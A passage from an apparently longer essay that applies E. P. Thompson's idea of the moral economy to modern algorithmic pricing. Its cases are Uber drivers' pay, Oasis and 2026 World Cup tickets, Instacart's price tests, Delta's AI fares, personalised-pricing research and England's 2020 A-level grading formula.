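All of this assumes that a driver receives a known share of the fare. Uber has since ended that arrangement in the United States by moving to what it calls upfront pricing, in which software sets the driver's pay for each trip instead of applying a fixed rate per mile and minute. Calacci and colleagues (2025) believe that Uber tried this in California in 2019 and extended it to many other markets in early 2022. *FairFare*, their paper, uses records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between January 2017 and November 2024. Customers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 before tips, or 55 per cent. Uber did not keep all of the remainder, because fares also include other fees.

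In Britain, Uber at first took a fixed 20 per cent of the fare, and later 25 per cent. It introduced what it called dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Since then it has calculated the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either party will cancel and other factors it does not disclose. Uber's chief executive told investors that it aimed to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour.

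In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers. British law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers pooled the records of 258 drivers who had done this, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

They calculated hourly pay using two definitions of working time. Uber counts only the time a driver spends on a trip or on the way to one, but an employment tribunal had ruled that waiting for a request also counts as work. After inflation, average pay by Uber's definition fell from £37.01 an hour in the year before the change to £35.91 in the year after, a drop of 3 per cent. By the tribunal's definition, it fell from £22.20 to £19.06, or 14 per cent. Most of the 14 per cent drop must therefore come from unpaid waiting. All these figures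 are before fuel, insurance and the cost of the car. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber has insisted that its share of fares remained stable. The average share did stay at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent. The two differ because Uber now loses money on some trips, which pulls the average down, and takes more than half the fare on others. Its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute than on cheaper ones.

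The study cannot establish how much of this resulted from dynamic pricing. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, which would have lengthened every driver's wait for trips under any pay formula. The drivers also volunteered for the study, and people with a grievance are more likely to request their data. The change in how Uber divides the fare can be attributed to dynamic pricing, because Uber's share could not vary from trip to trip under a fixed commission.

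Binns and colleagues also argue that drivers' knowledge of what a trip would pay lost much of its value. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay worse than guessing the average every time. But a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, which is hard to explain if the new system had made old experience useless. A model trained on 2023 trips also did very well on 2024. Drivers may have found pay unpredictable mainly while they were learning a new pattern.

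Drivers had other reasons to feel cheated. After the change, Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports, so some drivers asked their passengers what they had paid, much as the colliers at Burton upon Trent had found out the price of wheat. One learned that his passenger had paid £64, of which he received £32. Uber then banned drivers from asking. Its fixed commission may once have protected it from suspicion, as the Assize of Bread protected bakers. Once drivers could no longer see the company's share, some concluded that Uber was robbing both them and their passengers.

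The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls this the "algorithmic gamblification" of work. In the passage that Binns and colleagues quote, she argues that companies that collect data on workers and let software set their pay are changing the basic terms of pay, and so undermining the chance of a stable living. The comparison with gambling fits the drivers' accounts. They had to accept or refuse each offer without knowing what the next one would be, and some feared that refusing a bad trip would bring them fewer offers. Their objection is partly separate from how much they earn, since a low wage can be predictable. They expected to be able to work out a job's pay from the work it involved, and for years Uber had let them do so.

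### Oasis tickets and the missing algorithm

In August 2024 Ticketmaster sold more than 900,000 tickets for the reunion tour of the British rock band Oasis. All the shows sold out on the first day, according to Music Business Worldwide. Retail Systems' *Ticketmaster agrees to overhaul ticket pricing transparency after Oasis tour controversy* describes fans who queued online for hours and then found tickets advertised at £148.50 priced at more than £350. Many of them blamed an algorithm that raised prices as demand grew.

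The CMA investigated and found no evidence of one. Its chief executive, Cardell (2025), raised two other concerns in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Ticketmaster had not told people in the queue about the two price tiers for standing tickets, or warned them of the jump in price. It had also sold some seats as "platinum" for almost two and a half times the standard price, without making it clear enough that they came with no extra benefits.

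Ticketmaster promised to give fans 24 hours' notice of tiered prices, to show them the range of prices when they join a queue, and to stop using misleading labels. The company overstated its case when it said the CMA had confirmed that there had been "no unfair practices" (TicketNews, 2025). The CMA had made no finding either way on whether Ticketmaster broke consumer law, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) pointed out.

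The fans were wrong about how the prices had changed, just as people in the 1750s were wrong to believe that millers ground bones into flour. But they were right that somebody had withheld the price until they had queued for hours. Ticketmaster's promises do not limit what it can charge. The regulator supported the demand for open dealing, which the old market rules also protected, but did not address the demand for a lower price.

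Music Week's *Competition and Markets Authority secures commitments on fair treatment of fans* adds that the tour itself set the higher prices, to undercut unofficial resellers. If a ticket is worth £350 to somebody and the band sells it for £150, a reseller can pocket the difference. By charging more at the start, the band keeps that money, but this doesn't help a fan who has only £150.

### The 2026 World Cup

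FIFA, football's world governing body, went much further at the 2026 World Cup. It used dynamic pricing at a World Cup for the first time, and set group-match prices according to how attractive it thought each match was. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that tickets on general sale in December 2025 ranged from $140 for the cheapest group matches to $8,680 for the final. FIFA later raised prices for more than 90 of the 104 matches, by 34 per cent on average, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

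Supporters objected before most people could buy a ticket. In *Historically High World Cup Ticket Prices*, Football Supporters Europe calculated that a fan following a team from its first match to the final would pay at least $6,900, nearly five times as much as in 2022. FIFA's bid document had put the cost at $2,242. Football Supporters Europe called the prices a "monumental betrayal of the tradition of the World Cup" that ignored what supporters contribute to the spectacle. It also objected that fans of different teams would pay different prices for the same category of seat at the same stage of the tournament.

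On 16 December FIFA announced a fixed $60 ticket for every match, including the final. CBS News' *FIFA slashes price of some World Cup tickets* attributed the cut to the worldwide backlash. But in March 2026 Football Supporters Europe (FSE) and the consumer group Euroconsumers complained to the European Commission that FIFA had abused a monopoly. They alleged in *FSE & Euroconsumers file complaint to the European Commission against FIFA* that almost all the $60 tickets had gone before the general sale opened. They also objected that FIFA took 15 per cent from both the buyer and the seller on each ticket sold through its resale site, or $240 in total on an $800 ticket.

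FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, defended the prices as normal for the North American market. Ticket sales on the eve of the tournament support this for some matches but not others. The cheapest resale ticket for the final was $7,986, almost twice the price of the cheapest ticket on open sale in March ($4,185), so FIFA could reasonably say that it had been charging less than people would pay. For the United States' opening match, though, ABC News' *Still thinking about World Cup tickets?* (2026) found that FIFA's cheapest remaining seat was $1,120, while its own resale site had tickets from $661.25. More than 100 seats were still unsold, so the higher price cannot be justified as a way of sharing out scarce seats.

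FIFA could also cite a good cause, as in the doll auction for UNICEF. It described itself as a not-for-profit body that reinvests its World Cup revenue in football around the world (FIFA, 2025), but its critics evidently did not see it as a charity.

### Anger over things nobody needs

Thompson limited his idea of the moral economy to conflicts over essential food, so it does not cover Oasis tickets. Much of the anger over the tickets can be explained without it. People who queue for hours and then find that the price has more than doubled feel tricked, whatever they are buying.

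The World Cup is a closer match. Its supporters appealed to an established practice, named the people who had broken it, and claimed that loyal fans should come before strangers with more money. World Cup organisers have long set aside tickets for each national association, which usually passes them on to its most committed supporters. Preston's market gave townspeople a similar priority. One of the World Cup supporters' chief complaints was that FIFA had originally left its cheapest ticket category out of this allocation and put it on general sale. Because this claim is based on membership, it also comes close to Charles Tilly's test of a right that does not depend on money.

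Supporters have a further reason for thinking that they are owed something, because they help to make what FIFA sells. A World Cup match in a silent stadium would be poor to watch or televise, whereas a loaf tastes the same whoever else is eating it. Kapoor (2026), in *FIFA Has Made World Cup Tickets a Financial Instrument*, describes football as a matter of memory, identity and belonging. On this view, people who thought they belonged learn from a high price that they are only customers. Bread rioters did not have this grievance and supporters did not fear hunger, so the two movements share a way of arguing about duty more than a cause.

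Officials took up the supporters' complaint, though they had the strongest case where it involved deception. In May 2026 the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey demanded documents from FIFA. *Attorney General James and Attorney General Davenport Subpoena FIFA* (New York Attorney General's office, 2026) cites both soaring prices and reports that fans had not received the seats FIFA advertised. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation in June, also over the location and quality of seats.

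### Complaining and buying

The Irish Times' *Will fans finally say 'no' at World Cup 2026?* (2026) reported that almost 200,000 tickets for group matches were still available when the tournament opened. By the end, stadiums had been 99.7 per cent full and about 6.8 million people had attended, according to Geo News' *With more matches, World Cup shatters attendance and TV records* (2026). Oasis sold every ticket, and passengers still use Uber. People keep buying despite their complaints, but this may not mean they accept the prices.

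Full stadiums do not prove that anyone who complained about ticket prices also bought a ticket. FIFA had received more than 150 million ticket requests by late December, over twenty times the number of people who eventually attended. The complaints could have come largely from people who stayed at home, with the seats going to people who thought the price was fine. Attendance also includes people who bought cheap resale tickets at the last minute. Uber drivers provide clearer evidence, because those who criticised dynamic pricing in the researchers' workshop were still working under it.

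One of those drivers had challenged Uber about its share of a fare. By his account, the company replied, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". Economists have better evidence for this view than the company gave him. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues used almost 50 million records of people who opened Uber's app in four American cities. The surge multiplier moved in steps, so two people in almost identical conditions could see different fares because one of them fell just above a threshold. By comparing how often such people requested a ride, they estimated what passengers would have been willing to pay. The review *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation* gives the result as $1.60 of benefit for every dollar spent. On average, then, passengers who paid $20 would have paid $52 before giving up the ride, so they are not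 obviously victims of the service.

Another driver in the workshop gave the opposite account, saying of dynamic pricing that "we all agreed" because the drivers had no other option. Football Supporters Europe likewise refused to treat FIFA's sales as proof that its prices were fair, since fans could only "pay up or lose out". FIFA is the only original seller of World Cup tickets, and a supporter whose team reaches the final may never get another chance. Having no substitute is worse in some cases than in others. A fan can watch the final on television, but a driver with a car loan has to find other work, and somebody fleeing an armed siege may have no alternative at all.

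The $1.60 estimate is consistent with either account. A passenger might value a ride at $52 because the service is wonderful or because the last bus has gone. More importantly, a purchase shows only that the buyer preferred paying the price to going without. Labourers in 1795 bought bread at prices they thought wicked. Whether a seller is entitled to charge a price is a separate question, and buyers and non-buyers can agree on the answer.

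Better data could at least show how much choice people have. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes records from a ride platform on which nearby drivers bid for each trip. Passengers saw a menu of prices and waiting times and could decline them all. The data cover 1.9 million requests by 114,000 passengers between 2016 and 2018, so researchers can see how the same person chooses on different occasions. A passenger may well be trapped if they pay a high price only when the menu offers nothing else, but not if they regularly pay extra for the fastest car when a cheaper one is ten minutes away.

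An experiment could go further and test whether people object to surge pricing itself. Suppose a passenger pays $20 on four trips out of five and $40 on the fifth, an average of $24. The company could offer a flat fare of $24 instead. If most passengers turned it down, it would be hard to argue that they put up with surge pricing only for lack of an alternative. If they took it, they might disapprove of surges or might just like to know what they will pay. Passengers who never travel at busy times would be the most informative, because switching would cost them an extra $4 a trip. If they chose the flat fare anyway and gave fairness as their reason, they would be paying for a principle, as the Honiton lace-workers did.

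Researchers could also follow the passengers on either side of Cohen and colleagues' thresholds for a few months. The two groups would be alike except that one had paid a slightly higher multiplier on one night. If that group used the app less often after fares returned to normal, its members would be punishing the company or would have stopped trusting it, since passengers who cared only about the price of each ride would have no reason to stay away.

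### Thompson's conditions in the four cases

| Condition | Sydney fares, 2014 | UK drivers' pay, from 2023 | Oasis, 2024 | World Cup, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Yes, for a few hours | A living, though not food | No | No |
| Short supply | Yes | No, drivers waited for work | Yes | For some matches |
| Known custom | The normal fare | The 25 per cent commission | The advertised price | Earlier World Cups and the bid document |
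| Acknowledged duties | Uber apologised and paid refunds | Disputed | To be open about prices | Partly, in the $60 tickets |
| Outside support | Public outcry | Worker Info Exchange | CMA, on disclosure | Consumer groups and US officials |
| Common price and joint action | Yes, through social media | Only after drivers pooled their data | Partly, since the queue hid later prices | Yes, through supporters' groups |

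As in the surveys, necessity made little difference to whether people were angry, but it may have affected how quickly the seller gave in. Uber reversed itself within an hour in Sydney, while FIFA offered some cheap tickets and then kept raising the price of the rest. Four cases are too few to be sure, and a simpler explanation is that refunding one day's fares in one city cost Uber very little, whereas FIFA expected record revenue of more than $8 billion for the year.

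## Different prices for different shoppers: tests and reactions

Football supporters could criticise FIFA's ticket prices together because they could all see them. When a shop shows each customer a separate price, customers can't do the same until somebody discovers that the prices differ.

In September 2000, members of an online forum for film fans compared the prices Amazon was charging them for DVDs and found that they differed. One man deleted the cookies that identified him as a regular customer, and the price of a disc fell from $26.24 to $22.74. Amazon replied that it had been testing prices at random, without using information about its customers. It refunded 6,896 people an average of $3.10 each, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, called the test a mistake.

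### The Instacart tests

In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, a company whose software runs pricing experiments for retailers and brands. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. It wrote on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment," and called the price changes for any one shopper negligible.

Groundwork Collaborative investigated these experiments together with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation, and describes the work in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). They ran five tests in September 2025. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, selected the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. The shops were Safeways in Seattle and Washington, D.C., and Targets in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. The volunteers sent in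 screenshots of the prices and answered questions about themselves, but didn't buy anything.

For the fifth test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from another Washington Safeway. If Instacart had been varying prices by each shopper's location, the volunteers' prices should have been more alike than those on the video calls. The researchers could not tell the two sets of results apart.

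437 people reported prices, but many sent screenshots that were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analysed only 193 submissions. Of the items they checked, 74 per cent had more than one price. For those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13 per cent and reached 23 per cent. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Whole baskets differed by about 7 per cent on average. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

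The campaign's best-known claim was that these differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year. That is about 7 per cent of $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what such a family spends on groceries. It is the gap between a family that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest, if both buy all their groceries through Instacart. If Instacart assigned prices at random and reassigned them from one test to the next, most families would pay something in between, and $1,200 would overstate what the tests cost a typical household.

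### Random prices or personal prices

Instacart told the investigators that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained who saw which price, and found small differences that were not statistically meaningful. One volunteer with the cheapest basket was shown the highest price for peanut butter and for carrots, which is easier to explain by chance than by a judgement that this person could afford to pay more.

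The tests are good evidence that people saw different prices at the same moment, and they fit Instacart's claim that the differences were random. They cannot rule out a small effect of personal data, because the tests averaged fewer than 40 usable submissions each and the researchers had no record of what the volunteers had browsed or bought elsewhere.

In a random test, every shopper has the same chance of getting the high price, while personalised pricing charges particular people more, possibly the same ones every week. Someone could reasonably accept random tests and still object to personalised pricing. But a company can use the tests to prepare for personalised pricing, since it has to show people different prices before it can learn who will pay a higher one.

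The screenshots also showed that every volunteer at one Washington Safeway saw the same ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the bargain looked bigger to some shoppers. The complaint here is about honesty, and a rule requiring one price for everybody would not address it.

### What Instacart stopped doing

The investigators published their findings on 9 December 2025. Over the next two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters reported on 17 December that the FTC had opened an investigation. On 22 December Instacart ended all tests of item prices, admitting that they had "missed the mark for some customers". It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the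 same branch would see the same prices.

Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches, and Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could keep testing promotions and discounts. Before the reversal, it had told the investigators that brands advertising on its platform might use data on people's behaviour to decide on discounts. Instacart therefore ended the price differences that it attributed to chance but kept the discounts, which may be based partly on personal data, so the change did little for anyone who objected mainly to the use of that data.

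It was also hard to know whom to blame for a price. Instacart insisted that its retail partners set their own prices, but Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge, and testing how large that charge should be.

### Delta's AI fares

In autumn 2024 Delta Air Lines disclosed that it was using AI to help set some domestic fares, and compared the software to a "super analyst" assisting its staff. By July 2025 the AI, supplied by the Israeli firm Fetcherr, covered about 3 per cent of Delta's domestic routes. The Points Guy reported that Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, hoped to reach about 20 per cent by the end of the year.

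Democratic senators Ruben Gallego, Mark Warner and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Delta that month. They feared that fares would rise to each customer's "pain point", and objected that consumers could not know what data the companies would collect (Axios, 2025). Delta (2025) replied that the senators had wrongly assumed it used or intended to use AI for individualised pricing. Its denial referred to "individualized prices based on personal data", as quoted in *Delta Air Lines Responds to Concerns Over AI Pricing Practices* (Wessler, 2025).

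Gallego welcomed this, if true, but asked why Hauenstein had boasted to investors of wanting to "get you the right offer in your hand at the right time" (Sen. Ruben Gallego's office). In November, members of the House complained that Delta's reply had answered none of the senators' substantive questions (Rep. Chuy García's office, 2025). When Delta repeated its denial in October 2026, it ruled out individualised "offers" instead of "prices". An offer can include a discount or an upgrade, so the new wording may be broader.

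Hauenstein's remark and Delta's denial could both be true. Software can forecast demand for a flight from everybody's bookings and then show every customer the same fare, which would be dynamic pricing but not personalised pricing. Passengers cannot easily tell the two apart, because a fare may change between two searches when somebody else buys a seat. Using the Instacart method, a hundred people could look up the same flight at the same moment from different accounts. If they all saw the same fare, Delta's denial would be much more convincing.

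Delta also denied the practice rather than defending it, as did JetBlue, Walmart, Target and Instacart in the statements that Durbin collected in October 2026. FIFA's president had publicly defended high ticket prices as normal for the market, but none of these companies claimed a right to charge people according to their personal data. They may share the public's view, or they may only be aware of it and want to avoid trouble with regulators. Either way, they expected few customers to accept the practice.

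### How common personalised pricing is

Nobody has measured how many sellers set personal prices. The FTC's staff study of January 2025 found that the pricing firms it examined had worked with at least 250 clients, and that such firms could use signals as slight as a shopper's mouse movements (Fortune, 2026). But some clients may have bought only a tool that forecasts total sales, so they did not necessarily all set personal prices. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that month, has criticised the study as rushed and thinks the staff should have asked sellers directly instead of relying on the pricing firms.

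In August 2026 the FTC still considered the extent of personalised pricing "not well understood". A congressional inquiry learned little more. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft and two travel companies in March, and in September it told the FTC that consumers frequently could not determine whether their data affected a price. It noted that several of the companies own patents on technology to track customers' behaviour, but a patent does not show that a company uses the technology.

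Academic researchers have had the same difficulty. In a 2020 experimental study cited in *Personalised Pricing* (2025), A. Leibbrandt acknowledged that relatively little was known about how much online sellers use price discrimination (charging people different prices for the same thing). The retail analyst Neil Saunders told Marketplace in November 2026 that he did not think personalised pricing was widespread among mainstream retailers, though it was "cropping up more and more". The sellers' replies to the FTC's October orders, due within 45 days, should provide better evidence.

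### The case for personal prices

The best-known field experiment on personalised pricing was published in 2023 by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. It had been charging small businesses $99 a month. In the first stage, the site offered each new business customer one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicted how likely a business was to subscribe at each price, based on the answers it gave when signing up. They then used the model to calculate the most profitable single price, $249, and a separate price for each business. In the second stage, ZipRecruiter tested these prices on new customers.

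Charging everyone the best single price increased expected profit by 55 per cent over the old price, and personalised prices increased it by 86 per cent. More than 60 per cent of customers were better off with personalised prices than with the single price of $249. Customers as a whole were worse off, because those who paid more lost more than the others gained.

A study of the European ride platform on which drivers bid for trips found much the same pattern. Gilman (2026), in *Fine Print for Every Price*, reports that personalised pricing would make 62.5 per cent of riders better off than uniform pricing. Average prices would fall slightly and the number of rides would grow by up to 7.6 per cent, but riders' average welfare would also fall slightly because the platform would charge more to the riders least sensitive to price. Gilman, who used to work at the FTC, asks whether this outcome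 is really bad, since the winners include the most price-sensitive riders, who may be least able to afford an increase.

The question is fair, and people who assume that personalised pricing always raises prices cannot answer it. But the ZipRecruiter result depends heavily on which price is used for comparison. The 60 per cent were better off than they would have been at $249, a price ZipRecruiter had not been charging. Kahneman and colleagues' respondents would probably have compared the new prices with the old price of $99. Most of the extra profit came from raising the single price, which needs no personal data.

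A model trained only on purchases would treat a rich customer and a desperate one alike, since both will pay. Gilman is right that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes, but a poor person in urgent need could still end up in the group that pays more.

Competition could change the results too. A study by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, which the FTC cites, found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. The FTC concluded from the research that consumers become less likely to benefit as personalised pricing grows more sophisticated. Gilman objects that none of the cited papers reports such a general trend. Dubé and Misra's simulations support his objection: more detailed data sometimes helped customers and sometimes hurt them.

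### A crowd without a market-place

This leaves a problem for Thompson's model, whether or not personalised pricing does harm. Hidden dealing angered the rioters he studied, but an open market still gave them a price to argue about, and each buyer could see that the neighbours knew it too. That shared knowledge matters a great deal to anyone thinking of joining a protest, because it is dangerous to be the only person who turns up.

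At the Seattle Safeway in the Instacart tests, 62 per cent of the volunteers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, 22 per cent at $4.69, 8 per cent at $4.31 and 8 per cent at $3.99. An ordinary shopper who saw $4.89 would have had no reason to think anybody else saw $3.99. Even if she had learned that prices differed, she would not have known which of her neighbours were also paying the most.

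She would also have had trouble deciding what to demand. The Burton colliers could insist on wheat at five shillings because everyone in the market could check whether they got it. The slogan on Consumer Reports' *Groceries* (2025) petition, "The price should be the price!", doesn't include a figure. If Safeway had charged everyone the average, about $4.73, the 62 per cent would have saved 16 cents a box and everybody else would have paid more, including an extra 74 cents for those who had seen $3.99. A lower corn price helped everyone buying in an open market, but buyers with separate prices may have opposite interests in a single one.

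The conflict is worse when prices are personalised. In a random test, a shopper who gets a low price today may get a high one tomorrow, so nobody has a lasting reason to defend the system. With personalised prices, some people might get a lower price for years. If ZipRecruiter's customers had voted between personalised prices and $249 for everyone, each considering only its own bill, personalised prices would have won. Instacart's random tests may have been easier to oppose than a mature system of personalised pricing would be.

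Yet in polls, most people say they dislike personalised pricing. Some may assume they would pay more, which they cannot check. Others may object on principle, even if it would save them money. The secrecy that prevents protest also makes it hard to tell these two groups apart.

Secrecy may also help keep the low prices low. The FTC points out that people who do not know a price is personal cannot take steps to avoid it, such as browsing privately or going to another shop. If everyone who paid extra knew and left, the seller would have less reason to run the system. Gilman makes a related point against compulsory disclosure, which he thinks could change shoppers' behaviour and reduce the benefits.

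### What screenshots can replace

Two neighbours with phones could find a price difference in a minute once they think to look. Given the Seattle shares, two randomly chosen shoppers checking the crackers at the same time would see different prices about 55 per cent of the time. A screenshot also spreads easily, because it shows the product, the shop and the price, and people need no statistics to understand it. Gardner and Gedye (2026), colleagues of the investigators from More Perfect Union and Consumer Reports, described the method as "making the invisible visible" in a presentation to a United Nations working group.

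Finding the reason for a price difference is much harder than finding the difference. Two neighbours with different prices cannot tell whether the prices were assigned at random or based on a judgement about their incomes, and 193 submissions were not enough to rule out a small effect. The Burton colliers needed only one buyer and one seller, but online shoppers need a few hundred participants on a video call and someone who can do a statistical analysis.

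An organised test is also only a brief substitute for a market. Each Instacart test took about an hour, whereas markets were held every week. The investigators sensibly chose Instacart because it dominates online grocery delivery in the United States, but smaller companies may never get the same attention. If so, what people become angry about depends partly on what somebody has the money to test.

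The volunteers could not enforce anything either, whereas a crowd in a market could sell the corn itself. The Instacart volunteers gave their screenshots to researchers, who published them, and then politicians and regulators put pressure on the company. Instacart attributed its reversal to customer feedback. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, noted that it came after he had "sounded the alarm" (Senate Democrats). Groundwork, in its headline, credited the backlash, the FTC's investigation and its own report. All three had reasons to tell the story their way, but Instacart reversed course only 13 days after publication, and a possible federal investigation must have worried it at least as much as the complaints did.

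### Anger with organisers

Consumer Reports' petition against Instacart's pricing collected more than 42,000 signatures, a small number compared with the nearly 300 million orders Instacart handled in 2024. The signers had also chosen to visit a campaign page that led with the 23 per cent gap and the $1,200. The petition is therefore weak evidence of how many Americans objected, or how strongly.

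The anger shouldn't be dismissed just because somebody organised it. The food riots had ringleaders too, and an organiser can only succeed quickly if many people already half agree. The important question is whether those people would have objected to the mere fact that two shoppers saw different prices, or only to the campaigners' account of what it meant.

Some evidence suggests that shoppers object to the mere fact of being charged different prices. Amazon's customers complained in 2000, unprompted by any campaign, although the company was running what it described as a random test. The Dutch surveys in *Does everyone have a price?* found the same objection several years before anyone tested Instacart's prices. Ferguson, a Republican who thought little of his predecessor's study, agreed with the Democrats that shoppers expect one price for everyone.

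But the campaign also affected what people thought they were angry about. Many of Instacart's critics objected to the use of customers' data to set prices, which the tests had not found. The investigators' report was careful on this point, but a headline about AI and groceries easily leaves the impression that a computer used data about each family to set the prices they paid. Anger that depends on that impression is weaker evidence of a norm about equal prices, because the same people might not mind prices that varied at random.

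A future investigation could separate these explanations at little extra cost. After the volunteers took their screenshots, the researchers could show them everyone's prices without comment and ask whether the seller had done anything wrong. They could then tell half the volunteers that the prices were random and the other half that the seller had used personal data. The most interesting answers would come from people with the cheapest baskets, who were 8 per cent of the volunteers in Seattle. If they objected as strongly as those who saw the highest prices, self-interest could not explain their objection.

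The Instacart case is closer to the food riots than the other modern cases so far in that it involved eggs, bread and other food, although supply was not short. Shoppers could appeal to a clear custom, the single shelf price, and Instacart accepted that it had fallen short of what customers expected. Politicians and regulators took the shoppers' side within days. Shoppers lacked only a common price, until investigators assembled one from screenshots. Delta's passengers had a weaker custom to appeal to, because air fares have varied for decades and seats on a flight really are limited. Senators took their side, and the airline professed "zero tolerance" for discriminatory pricing. But passengers had no set of fares to compare, so they could not tell whether they had a grievance.

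## Protests against algorithms that allocate without a price

A company that overcharges people can refund them, as Uber did after the Sydney siege. When an institution uses a formula to hand out exam grades or vaccine doses, there is no money to return, and a better result for one person can mean a worse one for someone else. People who object to the outcome have to say what it should have been based on instead.

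### How England graded pupils without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A levels, because of Covid-19. Pupils usually take A levels at eighteen, and most university offers depend on the results. The education secretary told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

For each pupil in each subject, schools submitted the grade the pupil would most likely have got and the pupil's rank in the class. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the regulator trusted the ranks more because research had found that teachers are better at putting pupils in order than at predicting their grades, which they tend to set too high. In 2020 teachers' predictions would have put 37.7 per cent of A-level entries at grade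 A or above, up from 25.2 per cent in 2019.

For larger classes, Ofqual therefore set the predicted grades aside and kept the ranking. It forecast the share of each class that would reach a given grade or better with the formula

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in recent years. The next two terms, *q* and *p*, are based on results from GCSEs, the exams pupils take at sixteen. The term *q* is the share of this year's class that would reach the grade if the class did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results, and *p* is the same estimate for the school's earlier pupils. The difference, *q* − *p*, is how much stronger the new class looks based on GCSE results. The weight *r* shrinks this adjustment when GCSE records are missing.

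Ofqual's example is a class of 35 at a school where 6.7 per cent of earlier pupils got an A*, the top grade. The formula gives 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9 per cent. That is 2.8 pupils, so the top three in the ranking got an A*. The next five got an A, and so on down to the last pupil, who failed. Finally, Ofqual shifted the grade boundaries slightly to bring the national totals into line.

### A strong pupil at a school with weak results

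Suppose Maya ranks first in a chemistry class of 20 and her teacher expects her to get an A*. Her GCSE results put her in the top of ten equal national bands, while her classmates are all in the sixth. Everyone who took chemistry at her school in the past three years was also in the sixth band, and none of them got an A or an A*.

In the national table that Ofqual printed as an example, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top band got an A*, compared with 0.2 per cent in the sixth band. Maya therefore adds 0.36 to the number of A* grades the formula predicts for her class. The school's past results add nothing, and 0.36 rounds down to zero. For an A or better, the figures are 78.6 and 3.8 per cent, so she adds 0.75, which rounds up to one. Unless the national adjustment moves her, Maya gets an A. The school would need a second pupil with a record like hers before either could get an A*.

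At a school where a tenth of chemistry pupils usually got an A*, the top two in a class of 20 would get one, even if their GCSE results were ordinary.

An A was a reasonable forecast for Maya because it was the most common grade among pupils in her band, and nearly two-thirds of them did not get an A*. But an exam would have given her a chance to get one. A formula can predict grades fairly well across the country and still take that chance away from individual pupils.

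Some people made this objection before any pupil had a result. A letter in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of emails released through a freedom-of-information request, warned that the method would judge students on their schools' record "and not on individual merit", and that improving schools would suffer. Ofqual had considered giving such schools credit, but past GCSE data showed that fewer than one in a hundred had beaten the national trend two years running, so it could not tell which would keep improving.

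### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Because no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of four pupils, Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for very small classes, the formula alone for large ones, and a mixture in between. It measured class size as the harmonic mean (a type of average) of that year's entry and the total entry in the past years it used, and set the limits at 5 and 15. A class of 5 at a school with 15 earlier pupils counted as 7.5, so the teachers' grades got three-quarters of the weight.

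The reasoning was sound, but teachers' grades were generous, so pupils in small classes gained. Seventy per cent of the schools and colleges that entered pupils for German had groups small enough to use teachers' grades alone, compared with 8 per cent for psychology. The share of grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees and often have small classes, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges.

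Ofqual found no evidence that its process had introduced bias, and results by type of school vary every year. Still, the exception for small classes probably explains a good part of that gap. Ofqual could have offset the exception by marking larger classes down, but decided against this because it would directly harm their pupils.

### The four-day reversal

Pupils received their results on Thursday 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, about 280,000, and raised 2.2 per cent. Over the weekend pupils demonstrated in Westminster, chanting an obscenity about the algorithm and demanding their teachers' grades. The government gave way on Monday, six days after Scotland's government had abandoned a similar model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

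Secrecy added to the anger. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual offered schools a film and a factsheet about the model but withheld the precise details until results day. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted in Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*, said the lack of transparency had caused thousands of students "significant distress".

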